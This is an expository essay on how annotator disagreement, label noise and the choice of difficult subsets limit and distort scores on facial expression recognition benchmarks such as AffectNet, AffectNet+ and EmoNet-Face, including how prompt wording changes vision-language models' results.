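In 2017, Mollahosseini and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and tested it on the doubly labelled images. It gave the reference label for 72 per cent of the faces. The test covered only the eight expression labels, so this result is not directly comparable with the annotators' overall agreement of 60.7 per cent. On faces with those eight labels, in the proportions found in the sample, a second annotator repeats the first one's label about 69 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent excluding the second annotator's "none", "uncertain" and "non-face" answers. AlexNet's result lies between these two figures, and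 so within the human range.

Happy faces also made up about two-fifths of that test. When the researchers gave all eight labels equal weight, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. They then retrained it with larger penalties for mistakes on rare expressions, and it scored 63 per cent on the balanced version.

The doubly labelled images are private, so other researchers test their programs on AffectNet's public validation set. It contains 500 faces for each label, and only one annotator labelled each face. The seven-category test uses the 3,500 faces labelled as neutral or one of the six basic emotions. The eight-category test adds the 500 labelled as contempt.

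A fairer human reference for these balanced tests is the average of the eight expression rows in the table above. It is 66 per cent if the second annotator's "none", "uncertain" and "non-face" answers count as misses, and 72 per cent if they are left out. Someone who had to choose one of the eight labels would probably score between the two, because the faces that received those answers are likely to be harder than average. For the seven-category test, the same calculation gives 65 to 73 per cent.

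The best attainable accuracy should be at least as high as a second annotator's score. Its upper limit is less certain on a balanced test, because balancing gives rare labels more weight and the square-root rule no longer strictly applies. As a rough guide, the rule gives upper limits of 81 and 85 per cent for scores of 66 and 72 per cent.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on the validation set rose quickly at first but have risen slowly since about 2021. Most of the figures below come from the comparison in *LaCoVL-FER* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026). The others come from Georgiou and colleagues, *SRE-FER* and *Multimodal Prompt Alignment for Facial Expression Recognition* (2025), which introduced MPA-FER.

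| Program | Year | Seven categories | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAN | 2020 | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| TransFER | 2021 | 66.2% | – |
| POSTER | 2023 | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| QCS | 2025 | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| QWTR | 2025 | 68.4% | – |
| MPA-FER, larger version | 2025 | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| MHAN | 2026 | 67.7% | 65.1% |
| SRE-FER | 2026 | 67.8% | – |
| LaCoVL-FER | 2026 | 68.1% | 64.8% |

The best seven-category score rose by almost seven points between 2020 and 2021, and by less than three points in the next four years. The recent programs' scores are too close to show clearly which program is better. With 3,500 or 4,000 images, each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues also ran each experiment five times and reported the highest accuracy, which tends to overstate their program's performance.

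A few published scores are much higher. *ExpressNet-MoE* reports 72.6 per cent on eight categories, more than seven points above the best score in the table. Georgiou and colleagues list a 2020 network, BReG-NeXt, at 68.5 per cent on eight categories, more than three points above any later program in their table.

Another often-cited figure is 75 per cent, for a program called EmoNet. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, trace it to a test on a cleaned set of 2,733 images, in which each prediction also used a mirrored copy of the face. When they ran EmoNet and four other programs on the full eight-category set without mirrored copies, EmoNet scored 59.4 per cent and the best of the five, EmotiEffLib, scored 67.5.

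Excluding outliers, the best programs score 68 to 69 per cent on seven categories and 64 to 68 per cent on eight. These scores are in the lower half of the original range of 61 to 78 per cent. They are also close to what a second annotator would probably score on the same tests, which is 65 to 73 per cent on seven categories and 66 to 72 per cent on eight. The programs score above the 60.7 per cent agreement between the two annotators, but it's not clear that they recognise expressions better than people do.

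Any remaining gap is mostly on faces that aren't happy. *Navigating Label Ambiguity for Facial Expression Recognition in the Wild* (2025) reports a program that recognised 89 per cent of happy faces and between 60 and 66 per cent of each of the other six categories, averaging 63 or 64 per cent on those six. A second annotator would average 63 per cent on the same six if answers outside the seven categories count as misses, and 71 per cent if they are left out. So the program is either level with a second annotator on these categories or about seven points behind.

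### Valence and arousal

The annotators agreed much better on how pleasant an expression was (valence) than on how activated it was (arousal). Their scores correlated at 0.82 for valence and 0.57 for arousal across all the doubly labelled images with ratings, and at 0.95 and 0.77 when they had chosen the same category. The software probably contributed to the increase, because it warned annotators when a rating fell outside the region expected for the chosen emotion, such as a negative valence for a happy face, although they could ignore the warning.

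Correlations have a limit similar to the one for categories. Suppose each rating is a value that all annotators share plus the annotator's own error, and the errors are independent and equally large on average. A program that predicted the shared value perfectly would then correlate with one annotator at the square root of the correlation between two annotators. That limit is about 0.91 for valence and 0.75 for arousal.

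Researchers usually score programs by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower than the ordinary correlation if the predictions are shifted or stretched. On this measure, two annotators reached 0.82 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The best program listed by Georgiou and colleagues, from 2024, reached 0.73 and 0.64. It therefore matched the annotator's arousal ratings more closely than a second annotator did, but still fell short of the limit. On valence it scored below both the second annotator and the limit. The program was tested on the balanced validation set, while the annotators' figures come from the doubly labelled sample, so small differences shouldn't be given much weight.

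A weak program can also outscore people if the measure is poorly chosen. One of the simple methods from 2017 had a concordance of only 0.20 for arousal, yet it got the sign right on 75 per cent of images, while two annotators agreed on the sign for only 67 per cent. Most faces in AffectNet have slightly positive arousal, so the method probably did well by rarely predicting a negative value.

### Are the labels or the programs the limit?

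Georgiou and colleagues write that the flattening of scores is consistent with an "annotation-induced ceiling", and some of the evidence supports them. Three programs with very different starting points all score between 67 and 69 per cent on seven categories. POSTER builds on a network trained to recognise people's identities, MPA-FER on one trained to match pictures with captions, and SRE-FER on one that learned from pictures without any expression labels. If better ways of analysing a face no longer raise scores much, the reference answers are a plausible cause.

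But these programs also learned from the same AffectNet training labels, which include 146,198 happy faces and only 5,264 disgusted ones. A shortage of rare expressions could hold them all back in the same way. AlexNet gained nine points on the balanced test when the penalties were changed, without any change to the labels. Larger networks also still help a little. The larger version of MPA-FER scored about one point higher than the smaller one on both tests, which would be surprising if programs had already reached the limit.

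Tests on other image sets show a weakness that noisy test labels can't explain. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three programs on each of three collections of web images and tested each trained version on all three collections. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest program, POSTER++. ExpW is a set of about 92,000 web images.

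| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

Every row of the AffectNet column uses the same test faces and labels, so the labels set the same limit on accuracy in each. Yet accuracy falls from 67 to 49 per cent when the program learns from RAF-DB instead of AffectNet, and to 42 per cent when it learns from ExpW. Georgiou and colleagues report a similar drop for another program, S2D, from 66 to 48 per cent. Some of the drop must come from training set size, since RAF-DB has about 12,000 training images and AffectNet has more than 280,000. Differences in the pictures and in how annotators use the labels could account for the rest.

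In the first row, the program trained on AffectNet does better on RAF-DB than on AffectNet's own test. RAF-DB's easier mixture of expressions explains this apparent advantage, so the result does not prove that AffectNet's labels are the problem. Happy faces make up well over a third of the RAF-DB test. When Jamróz and colleagues gave each category equal weight, using a score that combines missed faces and false alarms, the same program got 0.63 on RAF-DB and 0.67 on AffectNet.

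Hallmen and colleagues investigated why programs fail on new collections by testing the five AffectNet-trained programs on photographs of children. They then retrained only the last step, which turns what a program has learned about faces into a label. Accuracy rose from between 48 and 66 per cent to between 75 and 91 per cent, on children who had not been in the retraining data. The programs had evidently already learned most of the relevant information but were using it to give the wrong labels. A last step retrained on one collection of children's faces did not carry over to another, so at least part of what it learned was specific to the collection.

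Noisy training labels seem to do less damage than one might expect. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 image sets and found that programs trained on large web collections such as AffectNet tended to do better on other sets, despite the noise. A program can average out careless labels over thousands of similar training faces, but each test face has a single label, so one annotator's odd choice counts as the right answer.

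I think the labels limit scores on AffectNet, but there is no good evidence that programs have reached that limit. If a second annotator can match 72 per cent of the labels on the eight-category test from the face alone, a program can too, and current programs are at least four points short. If the true figure is 66 per cent, they may be close to the limit or well below it. Two labels per face are not enough to tell. Either way, another point on the validation set would be weak evidence of progress. Georgiou and colleagues instead recommend testing programs on collections they were not trained on.

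## How difficult subsets are chosen and what the choice does to scores

A program can score well on most web collections by recognising happy and neutral faces. To test it on the rest, researchers pick out a difficult subset of images that people or programs disagree about or get wrong. How they pick these images can determine whether people or programs seem to do better on the subset.

### Ways to choose difficult images

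The easiest way to choose a difficult subset is to have one person look through a collection and mark the faces that seem confusing. This requires no votes or formula, but the subset then depends on what that person finds confusing. Someone who knows a face's existing label may mark the face because the label looks wrong, even if the expression is clear.

If several people have labelled each image, a researcher can calculate how much they disagree. With pₖ as the share of votes for label k, and K as the number of labels on the list, three common measures are:

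majority share = max(pₖ)

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

normalised entropy = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log K

A face counts as difficult if its majority share is low, or if its Gini impurity or entropy is high. Gini impurity is the chance that two randomly drawn votes differ. Normalised entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are spread evenly over all the labels. These measures can rank the same faces differently, as these examples with ten voters and eight labels show.

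| Votes | Majority share | Gini impurity | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5, 4 and 1 (face 34791) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The face with six votes for one label is the clearest of the three by majority share but the most difficult by Gini impurity and entropy, because its other four votes all went to different labels. Researchers can check whether a finding depends on the measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compares automatic scores for language models' answers with people's ratings, repeated its analysis with several measures and with subsets of 30 to 120 of the most disputed answers, and its findings stayed the same.

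*Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) selected videos by the entropy of the labels people gave them. Students acted out 40 emojis, software transferred their movements to synthetic faces, and about 30 people picked the best and second-best label for each of 2,111 videos. The team scored each video's ambiguity as 0.75 times the entropy of the first choices plus 0.25 times the entropy of the second choices, then compared the 300 most ambiguous videos with the 300 clearest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, answering once per video, named the label that people rated highest for 59 per cent of the clear videos and 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 60 and 27 per cent.

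Part of this drop comes from the reference answer, because luck partly determines which label ranks first when viewers are almost evenly split. The drop is smaller if a model gets credit for finding either of the top two labels. GPT-5.6-Terra finds 75 per cent of them in the clear videos and 60 per cent in the ambiguous ones. A single viewer would also match the top label less often on the ambiguous videos, so without a human score on the same videos, the drop does not show that models handle ambiguity worse than people do.

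Another option is to choose images with low per-image accuracy. A face can then count as easy or difficult with the same votes, depending on the reference answer.

Researchers can also choose images on which a program's answer differs from the label. Calling these answers errors assumes that the label is right. Researchers can also treat an image as difficult if a program gives no clear answer or several programs disagree, which requires no label.

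Programs and people often have difficulty with different faces. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) trained eight networks on the majority labels of FER+ and compared the networks' answers with people's votes on 3,572 test faces.

| | All eight networks agree | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agree | 815 | 186 |
| Annotators disagree | 1,195 | 1,376 |

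A subset limited to faces on which the networks disagree would leave out 1,195 (46 per cent) of the 2,571 faces on which people disagreed. Singh and Pakrashi treat these faces as a critical failure, because the networks' agreement hides an ambiguity that people noticed. That seems too strong. One dissenting vote in ten counts as disagreement, and networks trained on majority labels should all give the same answer even when people split seven to three. On 1,092 of the 1,195 faces, the networks' shared answer was the majority label. The result still shows that agreement between networks is poor evidence that a face is clear to people.

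### 800 confusing faces from AffectNet

Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, relied on one trained annotator to find difficult faces in AffectNet. The annotator went quickly through the images in each of eight categories and picked 100 per category that seemed confusing. Thirteen people recruited at Korea University then gave each of the 800 faces one of the eight labels and rated its valence and arousal on nine-point scales.

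Of their 10,400 votes, 8,658 (83.25 per cent) disagreed with the original label and 16.75 per cent agreed, although Kim and Wallraven put agreement at only 13 per cent in their discussion. Each original label covers exactly an eighth of the images, so people who ignored the faces would have matched it 12.5 per cent of the time, whichever labels they preferred. The votes agreed with the original labels only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of about 0.05.

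On a balanced set of ordinary AffectNet faces, a second annotator would repeat the label roughly 66 to 72 per cent of the time, so it does not follow that 83 per cent of AffectNet's labels are wrong. The raters in Korea had less training than AffectNet's annotators and a different cultural background, but most of the difference must come from the choice of images. The selection was much stricter for some categories than for others. AffectNet's public training set has about 134,000 happy faces and 3,750 contemptuous ones, so a selection of 100 faces is about one in 1,300 of the happy images and one in 38 of the contemptuous ones.

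Many of the faces the annotator picked probably had the wrong label rather than an unclear expression. If a face is ambiguous between its original label and one other emotion, the original label should still get a third or a half of the votes, but here it got a sixth on average. The annotator worked through one category at a time, so a face that did not fit its category would have stood out.

Many of the votes went to neutral and happy instead, and few to contempt, fear, sadness or disgust. Kim and Wallraven suggest that people may have matched their answers to how often they see each expression in daily life. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Since neutral and happy faces are by far the most common on the web, most faces that an annotator mistakenly labels as contempt will be neutral or happy. People's habits probably matter too, because the relabelling of FER2013 also moved thousands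 of faces to neutral, and nobody had chosen those faces for being confusing.

Kim and Wallraven measured consistency by correlating each person's answers with everyone else's. The average correlation was 0.55 for labels, 0.865 for valence and 0.468 for arousal. They describe the label figure as a correlation between "voting patterns", which differs from the share of faces on which two people agree. Two people who use "neutral" equally often but for different faces can have similar voting patterns.

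The valence figure is surprisingly high for faces picked as confusing. AffectNet's own annotators had a correlation of 0.82 on ordinary images, using software that warned them about unusual ratings. The raters in Korea had no such warnings and agreed at least as well about how pleasant the faces looked. This is further evidence that many of the expressions were readable and their labels were wrong.

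Kim and Wallraven also trained several versions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on AffectNet. The best version matched 59 per cent of the labels in the validation set, but on the 800 faces it used the eight labels in quite different proportions from people. A version with a lighter training schedule, which matched about 54 per cent, came closest to people's proportions. Kim and Wallraven suggest that light training may be more like human learning. But this version processed about 512,000 images, counting repeats, and another that stopped after 288,000 resembled people less. Each comparison uses only eight proportions, so the closer match could easily be chance.

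The comparison on valence and arousal is more informative. A lightly trained network's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.866 for valence and 0.504 for arousal, about as well as two people's ratings did. By the square-root rule from the previous section, a perfect program could reach about 0.93 and 0.68. The network was therefore about as good as an additional human rater on these faces, and it could still improve.

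### How AffectNet+ sorts faces by difficulty

AffectNet+ keeps AffectNet's images and original labels and adds soft labels, which are separate scores for how strongly a face shows each of the eight expressions. Fard and colleagues had no money or time to train people to give such scores, so they used 32 networks trained on the private AffectNet images that had labels from at least two annotators.

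Three networks of different designs estimate the probability that a face shows each expression. A fourth is trained to estimate these probabilities and also to list the facial muscle movements that belong to the expression. Nobody coded the movements in each picture for training. They came from a table of movements that normally go with the labelled emotion, so this network mostly learned from the same labels in another form.

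Each probability is then multiplied by a confidence weight, which reflects how well that network recognised the expression in a test. The soft label for an expression is

½ × (average weighted probability from the three networks + weighted probability from the muscle-movement network)

The team then calls an image Easy if its original label has the highest of these scores, Challenging if the label has the second- or third-highest, and Difficult if it ranks lower. People supplied the original labels and the labels that the networks learned from. Nobody judged how difficult any image was, so "Difficult" means that a group of networks strongly disagrees with one annotator.

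The table below compares this sorting of the training images with how often a second annotator repeated each label. It leaves out answers other than the eight expressions. AffectNet has more than three times as many angry faces as fearful ones, so the published counts for fear and anger appear to be swapped. The table corrects this.

| Original label | Easy | Challenging | Difficult | Second annotator agrees |
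|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 86% | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Neutral | 69% | 20% | 12% | 62% |
| Anger | 43% | 36% | 22% | 70% |
| Surprise | 35% | 33% | 32% | 73% |
| Sad | 32% | 43% | 24% | 75% |
| Fear | 27% | 36% | 38% | 65% |
| Disgust | 26% | 44% | 30% | 73% |
| Contempt | 13% | 65% | 22% | 71% |

The Easy column shows how often the networks' top answer matches the annotator's label, so it can be compared with the last column. The two figures are equal for happy faces, but for contempt the networks match the label 13 per cent of the time and a second annotator matches it 71 per cent of the time. This gap suggests that the networks are bad at recognising contempt, whereas Fard and colleagues take the small number of Easy contemptuous faces as a sign that contempt is highly ambiguous. Neutral is the label on which annotators agree least, yet it ranks second in the Easy column.

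The confidence weights come from a test on 800 faces, 100 per expression, that Fard and colleagues chose because all annotators agreed on the label. A network's success on such clear faces is a poor guide to how far to trust it on unclear ones. Fard and colleagues also report two different figures for how well the muscle-movement network recognises fear, 89 per cent in one table and 60 per cent in another.

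Handwriting recognition shows how much easier a test can be when annotators agree on every item. In *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023), a program misread 5.6 per cent of characters in lines that both annotators had transcribed identically. A second version, trained and tested on a random split of the lines, misread 10.5 per cent. Some of the difference may come from wrong transcriptions in the random test, but the lines with perfect agreement also tended to be short and legible. Limiting a test to the emotions on which raters agree most, as Hallmen and colleagues do with EmoNet-Face, can make it easier in a similar way.

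Fard and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each AffectNet+ subset and tested it on validation images from the same subset. The networks were right on 86 per cent of Easy images, 52 per cent of Challenging ones and 34 per cent of Difficult ones. They conclude that the expressions become less intense and more ambiguous from Easy to Difficult. But the scores would fall this way even if the subsets differed only in how often the annotator had made a mistake. ResNet-50 is also one of the designs used to sort the images into subsets. By definition, the sorting networks would score 100 per cent on the Easy images and zero on the rest.

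The 34 per cent is also hard to interpret because the network was trained only on Difficult images. The sorting networks gave the label of every such image a low probability, so a network trained only on these images can learn to avoid the obvious answer. A program without this training would probably score lower on Difficult images.

Fard and colleagues asked six trained students to judge the soft labels on 4,000 validation images. The students thought the soft label described the face better than the original label 65 per cent of the time, and preferred the original 22 per cent of the time. When they had to pick between a face's own soft label and one from a random image, they were right 81 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This is decent evidence that soft labels carry useful information, although a random soft label will often point to a different emotion, which makes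 the choice easier. The students never judged whether the Difficult faces were difficult.

### Why the raters who choose the images score too low

Suppose every image in a collection is equally hard, and each rater has a 70 per cent chance of giving the reference answer on any of them. Five people rate each image, and a researcher calls an image difficult if no more than two of them get it right. The chance of this is

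0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.163

so about 16 per cent of the images end up in the difficult subset. On those images, the five raters gave the reference answer only 36 per cent of the time. But the images are no harder than the others, and five new raters would score 70 per cent on them. The subset consists of images on which the original raters happened to do badly.

A program that is right on 70 per cent of the whole collection would also be right on about 70 per cent of this subset. It would seem to beat people by 34 points on difficult faces, although it is no better than they are.

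Real images do differ in difficulty, so new raters will usually find a difficult subset harder than the full set, but not as hard as it was for the raters who chose it. If the true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for shares between 0 and 1, the expected accuracy of a new rater on an image is

(n × share of the n raters who were right + m × average accuracy over all images) ÷ (n + m)

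The larger the number m, the more similar the images are in difficulty. If the average accuracy is μ, the variance of the images' true accuracies is μ(1 − μ) ÷ (m + 1).

For example, if the average is 70 per cent and m is 5, the standard deviation between images is 19 points. With five raters, the formula gives equal weight to their answers and to the overall average. About 23 per cent of images have at most two of the five answers correct. The five raters score 30 per cent on these images, while new raters would score 50 per cent. With 40 raters per image, their answers would get 89 per cent of the weight, so the bias would be much smaller.

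*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found this effect with ImageNet, a large, well-known collection of labelled photographs used to test object recognition. Another team had built a new version of ImageNet and tried to match the original's difficulty, using the share of about ten workers who agreed that a picture showed the named object. Programs scored 11.7 points lower on the new pictures, which was puzzling if the two sets were equally difficult.

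The new pictures were less clear than the ImageNet pictures they were meant to match. They came from a pool in which most pictures were less clear than ImageNet's, so a picture's high score from ten workers was often just luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look two-headed until someone flips them again. When the team showed the pictures to 40 new workers, they accepted the label in 85 per cent of judgements of the old pictures and 81 per cent of the new. After correcting for the bias, the team estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

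### Choosing with one group and measuring with another

The solution is to choose images using one group's answers and calculate human accuracy from another's. Luck in the first group's answers to an image doesn't predict luck in the second's, so the second group's average is an unbiased estimate of how hard the chosen images are. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with the original ImageNet workers, using five workers' answers to choose images and the rest to check them. Estimates from the five workers' answers overstated the images' clarity by two to three points.

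If a set has ten votes per image, as FER+ does, a researcher can choose the difficult images with five votes, measure human agreement with the other five, then swap the groups and average the two results. The reference answer must also come from outside the measuring group, because otherwise those raters would help decide what counts as correct. AffectNet's private images include 3,672 with at least three labels each, enough for a small version of this test.

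Kim and Wallraven's study meets this condition, since one annotator chose the faces and thirteen other people labelled them. The 16.75 per cent match is therefore a fair estimate of how often people like these raters would give the original labels to those 800 faces, but it cannot be extended to the rest of AffectNet.

### Choosing images that one program gets wrong

The same bias affects a program if its own mistakes determine which images count as difficult. The table below assumes that a person, program A and program B are equally likely to answer correctly on any given image, and that the images vary in difficulty as in the earlier example with m = 5.

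| | All images | At most two of five raters right | Program A wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five raters | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| New raters | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Program A | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Program B | 70% | 50% | 58% |

If the five raters choose the images, both programs seem to beat the raters by 20 points. If program A's errors determine which images are chosen, people seem to beat program A by 58 points. Neither result reflects any difference in ability. Retesting program A will not help if it always gives the same answer to the same image, because it will repeat its mistakes.

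Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, compared the scores of 18 language models before and after an automatic filter removed easy examples. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model's representations, none scored above 45 per cent.

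The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, so the filter found examples that were difficult in general. But a model did especially badly when the filter was based on it, and the ranking of the other models depended on which model was used to filter. The filter also kept an unusually large share of examples on which annotators disagreed, so a ranking based on such a test depends heavily on the examples with the most questionable labels.

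*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a test in which language models infer facts about a speaker from text, includes extra examples on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels. The paper acknowledges that testing the same model on these examples is partly circular. To address this, people relabelled the examples, at first without seeing the model's answers, and the paper also tested other models. Relabelling reduces the bias a lot because the model's answers can now be marked correct, but the model's real mistakes are still more common in the test than in the original collection. For facial expression tests, it seems best to leave the model that chose the images, and its close relatives, out of the ranking.

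### Ambiguous faces, wrong labels and poor images

An image can end up in a difficult subset because the expression is ambiguous, the label is wrong or the picture is too poor to judge. Choosing images by low per-image accuracy tends to pick out the mislabelled ones first. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 faces, 800 are clear, 150 are ambiguous and 50 have a wrong label. A rater gives the reference answer 90 per cent of the time on the clear faces, 50 per cent on the ambiguous ones and 5 per cent on the mislabelled ones. A subset of the faces for which at most one of five raters gives the reference answer will contain about 49 mislabelled faces, 28 ambiguous ones and almost no clear ones. Wrong labels make up 5 per cent of the collection but 63 per cent of the subset.

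New raters would score only 22 per cent on this subset, mostly because they read the mislabelled faces correctly. A program could easily outscore these raters by learning the annotators' mistakes, and a program that read every face perfectly would score badly.

New votes can usually separate wrong labels from ambiguous expressions. If a face is labeled "fear" but nine out of ten new raters call it surprised, the expression is clear and the label should change. If the votes split as they did for face 34791, more votes will not settle which label is right. The face should keep both labels, and the scoring rule should allow for both. Removing such faces would make the test easier and hide the cases where people really disagree.

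Votes alone are less useful for spotting poor images, because people may disagree about a blurred or badly cropped face as well as an ambiguous expression. It helps to ask raters whether they can see the face properly, as FER+ did in part by offering "unknown" and "not a face" as answers. Azari and colleagues let viewers report videos in which the synthetic face looked unstable and removed those that at least two people had reported, which reduced the set from 2,400 to 2,111. Researchers who want to measure how well a program copes with bad pictures should keep them but report that score separately.

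*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a program's uncertainty score can be high both for an ambiguous face and for a picture unlike anything in the training data, so a single score does not separate the two. More training on similar pictures may fix the program's trouble with an unfamiliar camera angle, but it will not make people agree about an ambiguous expression.

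## EmoNet-Face and expert ratings of forty emotions

In the EmoNet-Face benchmark, led by the German non-profit LAION, experts rated each face on forty emotions separately, so they could mark one face as showing both fear and surprise. Four experts rated each portrait, so a program's ratings can be compared with those of one expert or with the combined ratings of several.

Schuhmann and colleagues built the list of emotions by having GPT-4 pick emotion words out of the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions*. Removing duplicates left 170 words, which the team and several psychologists grouped into forty categories. Some words are in two categories. "Loathing" is in both contempt and disgust, and "bliss" is in both elation and pleasure, so two experts who read a face the same way could still rate different categories.

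The team checked the generated portraits by hand and rejected those with visual faults or ambiguous expressions. Raters should therefore agree more often on the remaining faces than on a random selection.

Eight experts recruited through the freelance platform Upwork shared the rating of the 2,500 portraits. Four of them scored each portrait from 0 to 7 on all forty emotions, for 400,000 scores in total. Emotions left blank counted as 0. On average, an expert scored about eight emotions above 0 per portrait.

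### How far the experts agreed

Across the forty emotions, the average weighted kappa between two experts was 0.20 and the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19. Schuhmann and colleagues call this "moderate" agreement, which is generous, since their own charts use 0.67 as the threshold for acceptable alpha. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against universal grades such as "good" and "poor" for ratings of this kind, because the lowest possible value depends on the number of annotators and measures differ in how they respond to rare labels.

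Agreement among the expert raters varied widely by emotion. Alpha was 0.58 for elation, 0.56 for amusement and 0.46 for anger, but about zero for concentration and contemplation. It was below 0.10 for eleven of the forty emotions.

Schuhmann and colleagues take this spread as a sign that ambiguous images, rather than annotators' errors, cause most of the disagreement. Careless experts would have disagreed about elation too, but the spread would look much the same if the experts understood some category names differently. One expert might call a still face with lowered eyes contemplative and another numb or tired, without either finding the face unclear.

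### The verdict on vision-language models

Schuhmann and colleagues asked vision-language models to write their ratings for each portrait, then extracted the numbers from the text with software. They used two prompts. In one, they gave no examples and required exactly 25 emotions to have ratings above zero. In the other, they included worked examples and asked for a rating and a justification for each of 44 qualities, without fixing how many ratings had to be above zero.

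Several models refused or gave answers that the software could not read. GPT-4o rejected the prompt with examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned nothing for the prompt without examples. The team counted such failures as zero agreement and concluded that vision-language models on average "do not offer a dependable improvement over random guessing".

The benchmark's own results are more mixed than this. The table gives the average weighted kappa with the experts over all forty emotions. EmpathicInsight-Face is the program the team trained for the task.

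| Rater | Weighted kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Best expert | 0.219 |
| Average of the eight experts | 0.181 |
| EmpathicInsight-Face Large | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 25 emotions demanded | 0.162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt with examples | 0.150 |
| EmpathicInsight-Face Small | 0.144 |
| Weakest expert | 0.131 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompt with examples | 0.120 |
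| Six other runs of vision-language models | −0.003 to 0.002 |
| Random ratings | 0.000 |

Three of the ten vision-language model runs beat at least one expert, and six were at chance. The average across all ten, 0.06, is not representative of any single run.

### A program at the level of one expert

EmpathicInsight-Face uses an existing image network, SigLIP2, to turn a portrait into 1,152 numbers. Forty small networks, one for each emotion, then turn these numbers into ratings. The larger version was trained on about 203,000 generated portraits, then further on about 20,000 of them that people had also labelled as showing or not showing a particular emotion.

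The team trained its own program on the 203,000 portraits using labels from Google's Gemini models, although it reported that such vision-language models were no better than chance on average. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at chance on the benchmark when it had to list 25 emotions. For the training labels, the team prompted it for only the five most evident ones.

The claim that EmpathicInsight-Face reached expert level is based on a statistical test, which found no significant difference between the model's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with one another (a difference of 0.019, p = 0.103). This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the table supports the claim, since the larger version of the model scored almost exactly the same as the average expert and better than three of the eight.

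In *DO THEY SEE WHAT WE SEE?*, LAION's public announcement, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) describe this as "human-expert-level performance". The program does match one expert working alone, but it did clearly worse than four experts combined in the team's blind test. Two people who had not rated the portraits looked at 999 of them and, for each, chose between two lists of five emotions, one based on the median of the four experts' ratings and the other from the program. They preferred the experts' list 71 per cent of the time.

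The chart described in The Decoder's *LAION and Intel introduce tools that help AI gauge the intensity* shows a rank correlation of about 0.40 between the program's ratings and the experts', which measures how similarly they order the portraits on an emotion. The article says the ratings align "up to 40 percent of the time", which makes the result harder to interpret because the correlation does not mean that the program and the experts agree on 40 per cent of the portraits.

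The team also reports 75.7 per cent accuracy on about 31,000 AffectNet photographs. This should not be compared with the 64 to 68 per cent that the best programs usually score on eight categories, because the scoring rule was different. An AffectNet emotion counted as present if any of the matching EmoNet-Face emotions passed a low threshold, so several emotions could apparently count as present for the same face. The team also matched the forty emotions to AffectNet's eight in some odd ways, such as treating infatuation as sadness. It used a different matching for another set of photographs, so it may have fitted each one to the test images.

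### The same model under two prompts

In October 2026, Hallmen and colleagues published a re-measurement of the benchmark. They began with the answers Schuhmann's team had collected and focused on the five emotions that experts rated most reliably: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. For these emotions, the weighted kappa between two experts is 0.468.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same portraits under two prompts. When it had to list 25 emotions, its kappa with an individual expert was −0.001. When the prompt included examples, it listed about five emotions per portrait and its kappa was 0.432, close to the experts. The chance-level score therefore can't mean that the model is unable to read these faces.

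Hallmen and colleagues blame the prompt, particularly its requirement to list 25 emotions. A model that detects three emotions in a face has to add 22 more, most of which the experts will have rated 0. Five models listed 25 emotions for nearly every portrait, and all scored at chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same instruction but varied the number from face to face, and scored 0.527.

The prompt can't be the only factor, because Claude 3.7 scored at chance with the prompt that gave examples and set no fixed number of emotions. The two prompts also differ in their examples and answer format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of requiring 25 emotions.

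That demand alone also seems unlikely to push a score to zero. A model could rate the emotions it detects at 6 and the invented ones at 1, and its ratings would still show which faces look elated. Hallmen and colleagues repeated the benchmark's procedure, which discards any reply without exactly 25 emotions and asks again, up to 20 times. Gemma-3-12b, a fairly small Google model, scored 0.491 under that procedure, above the agreement between two experts.

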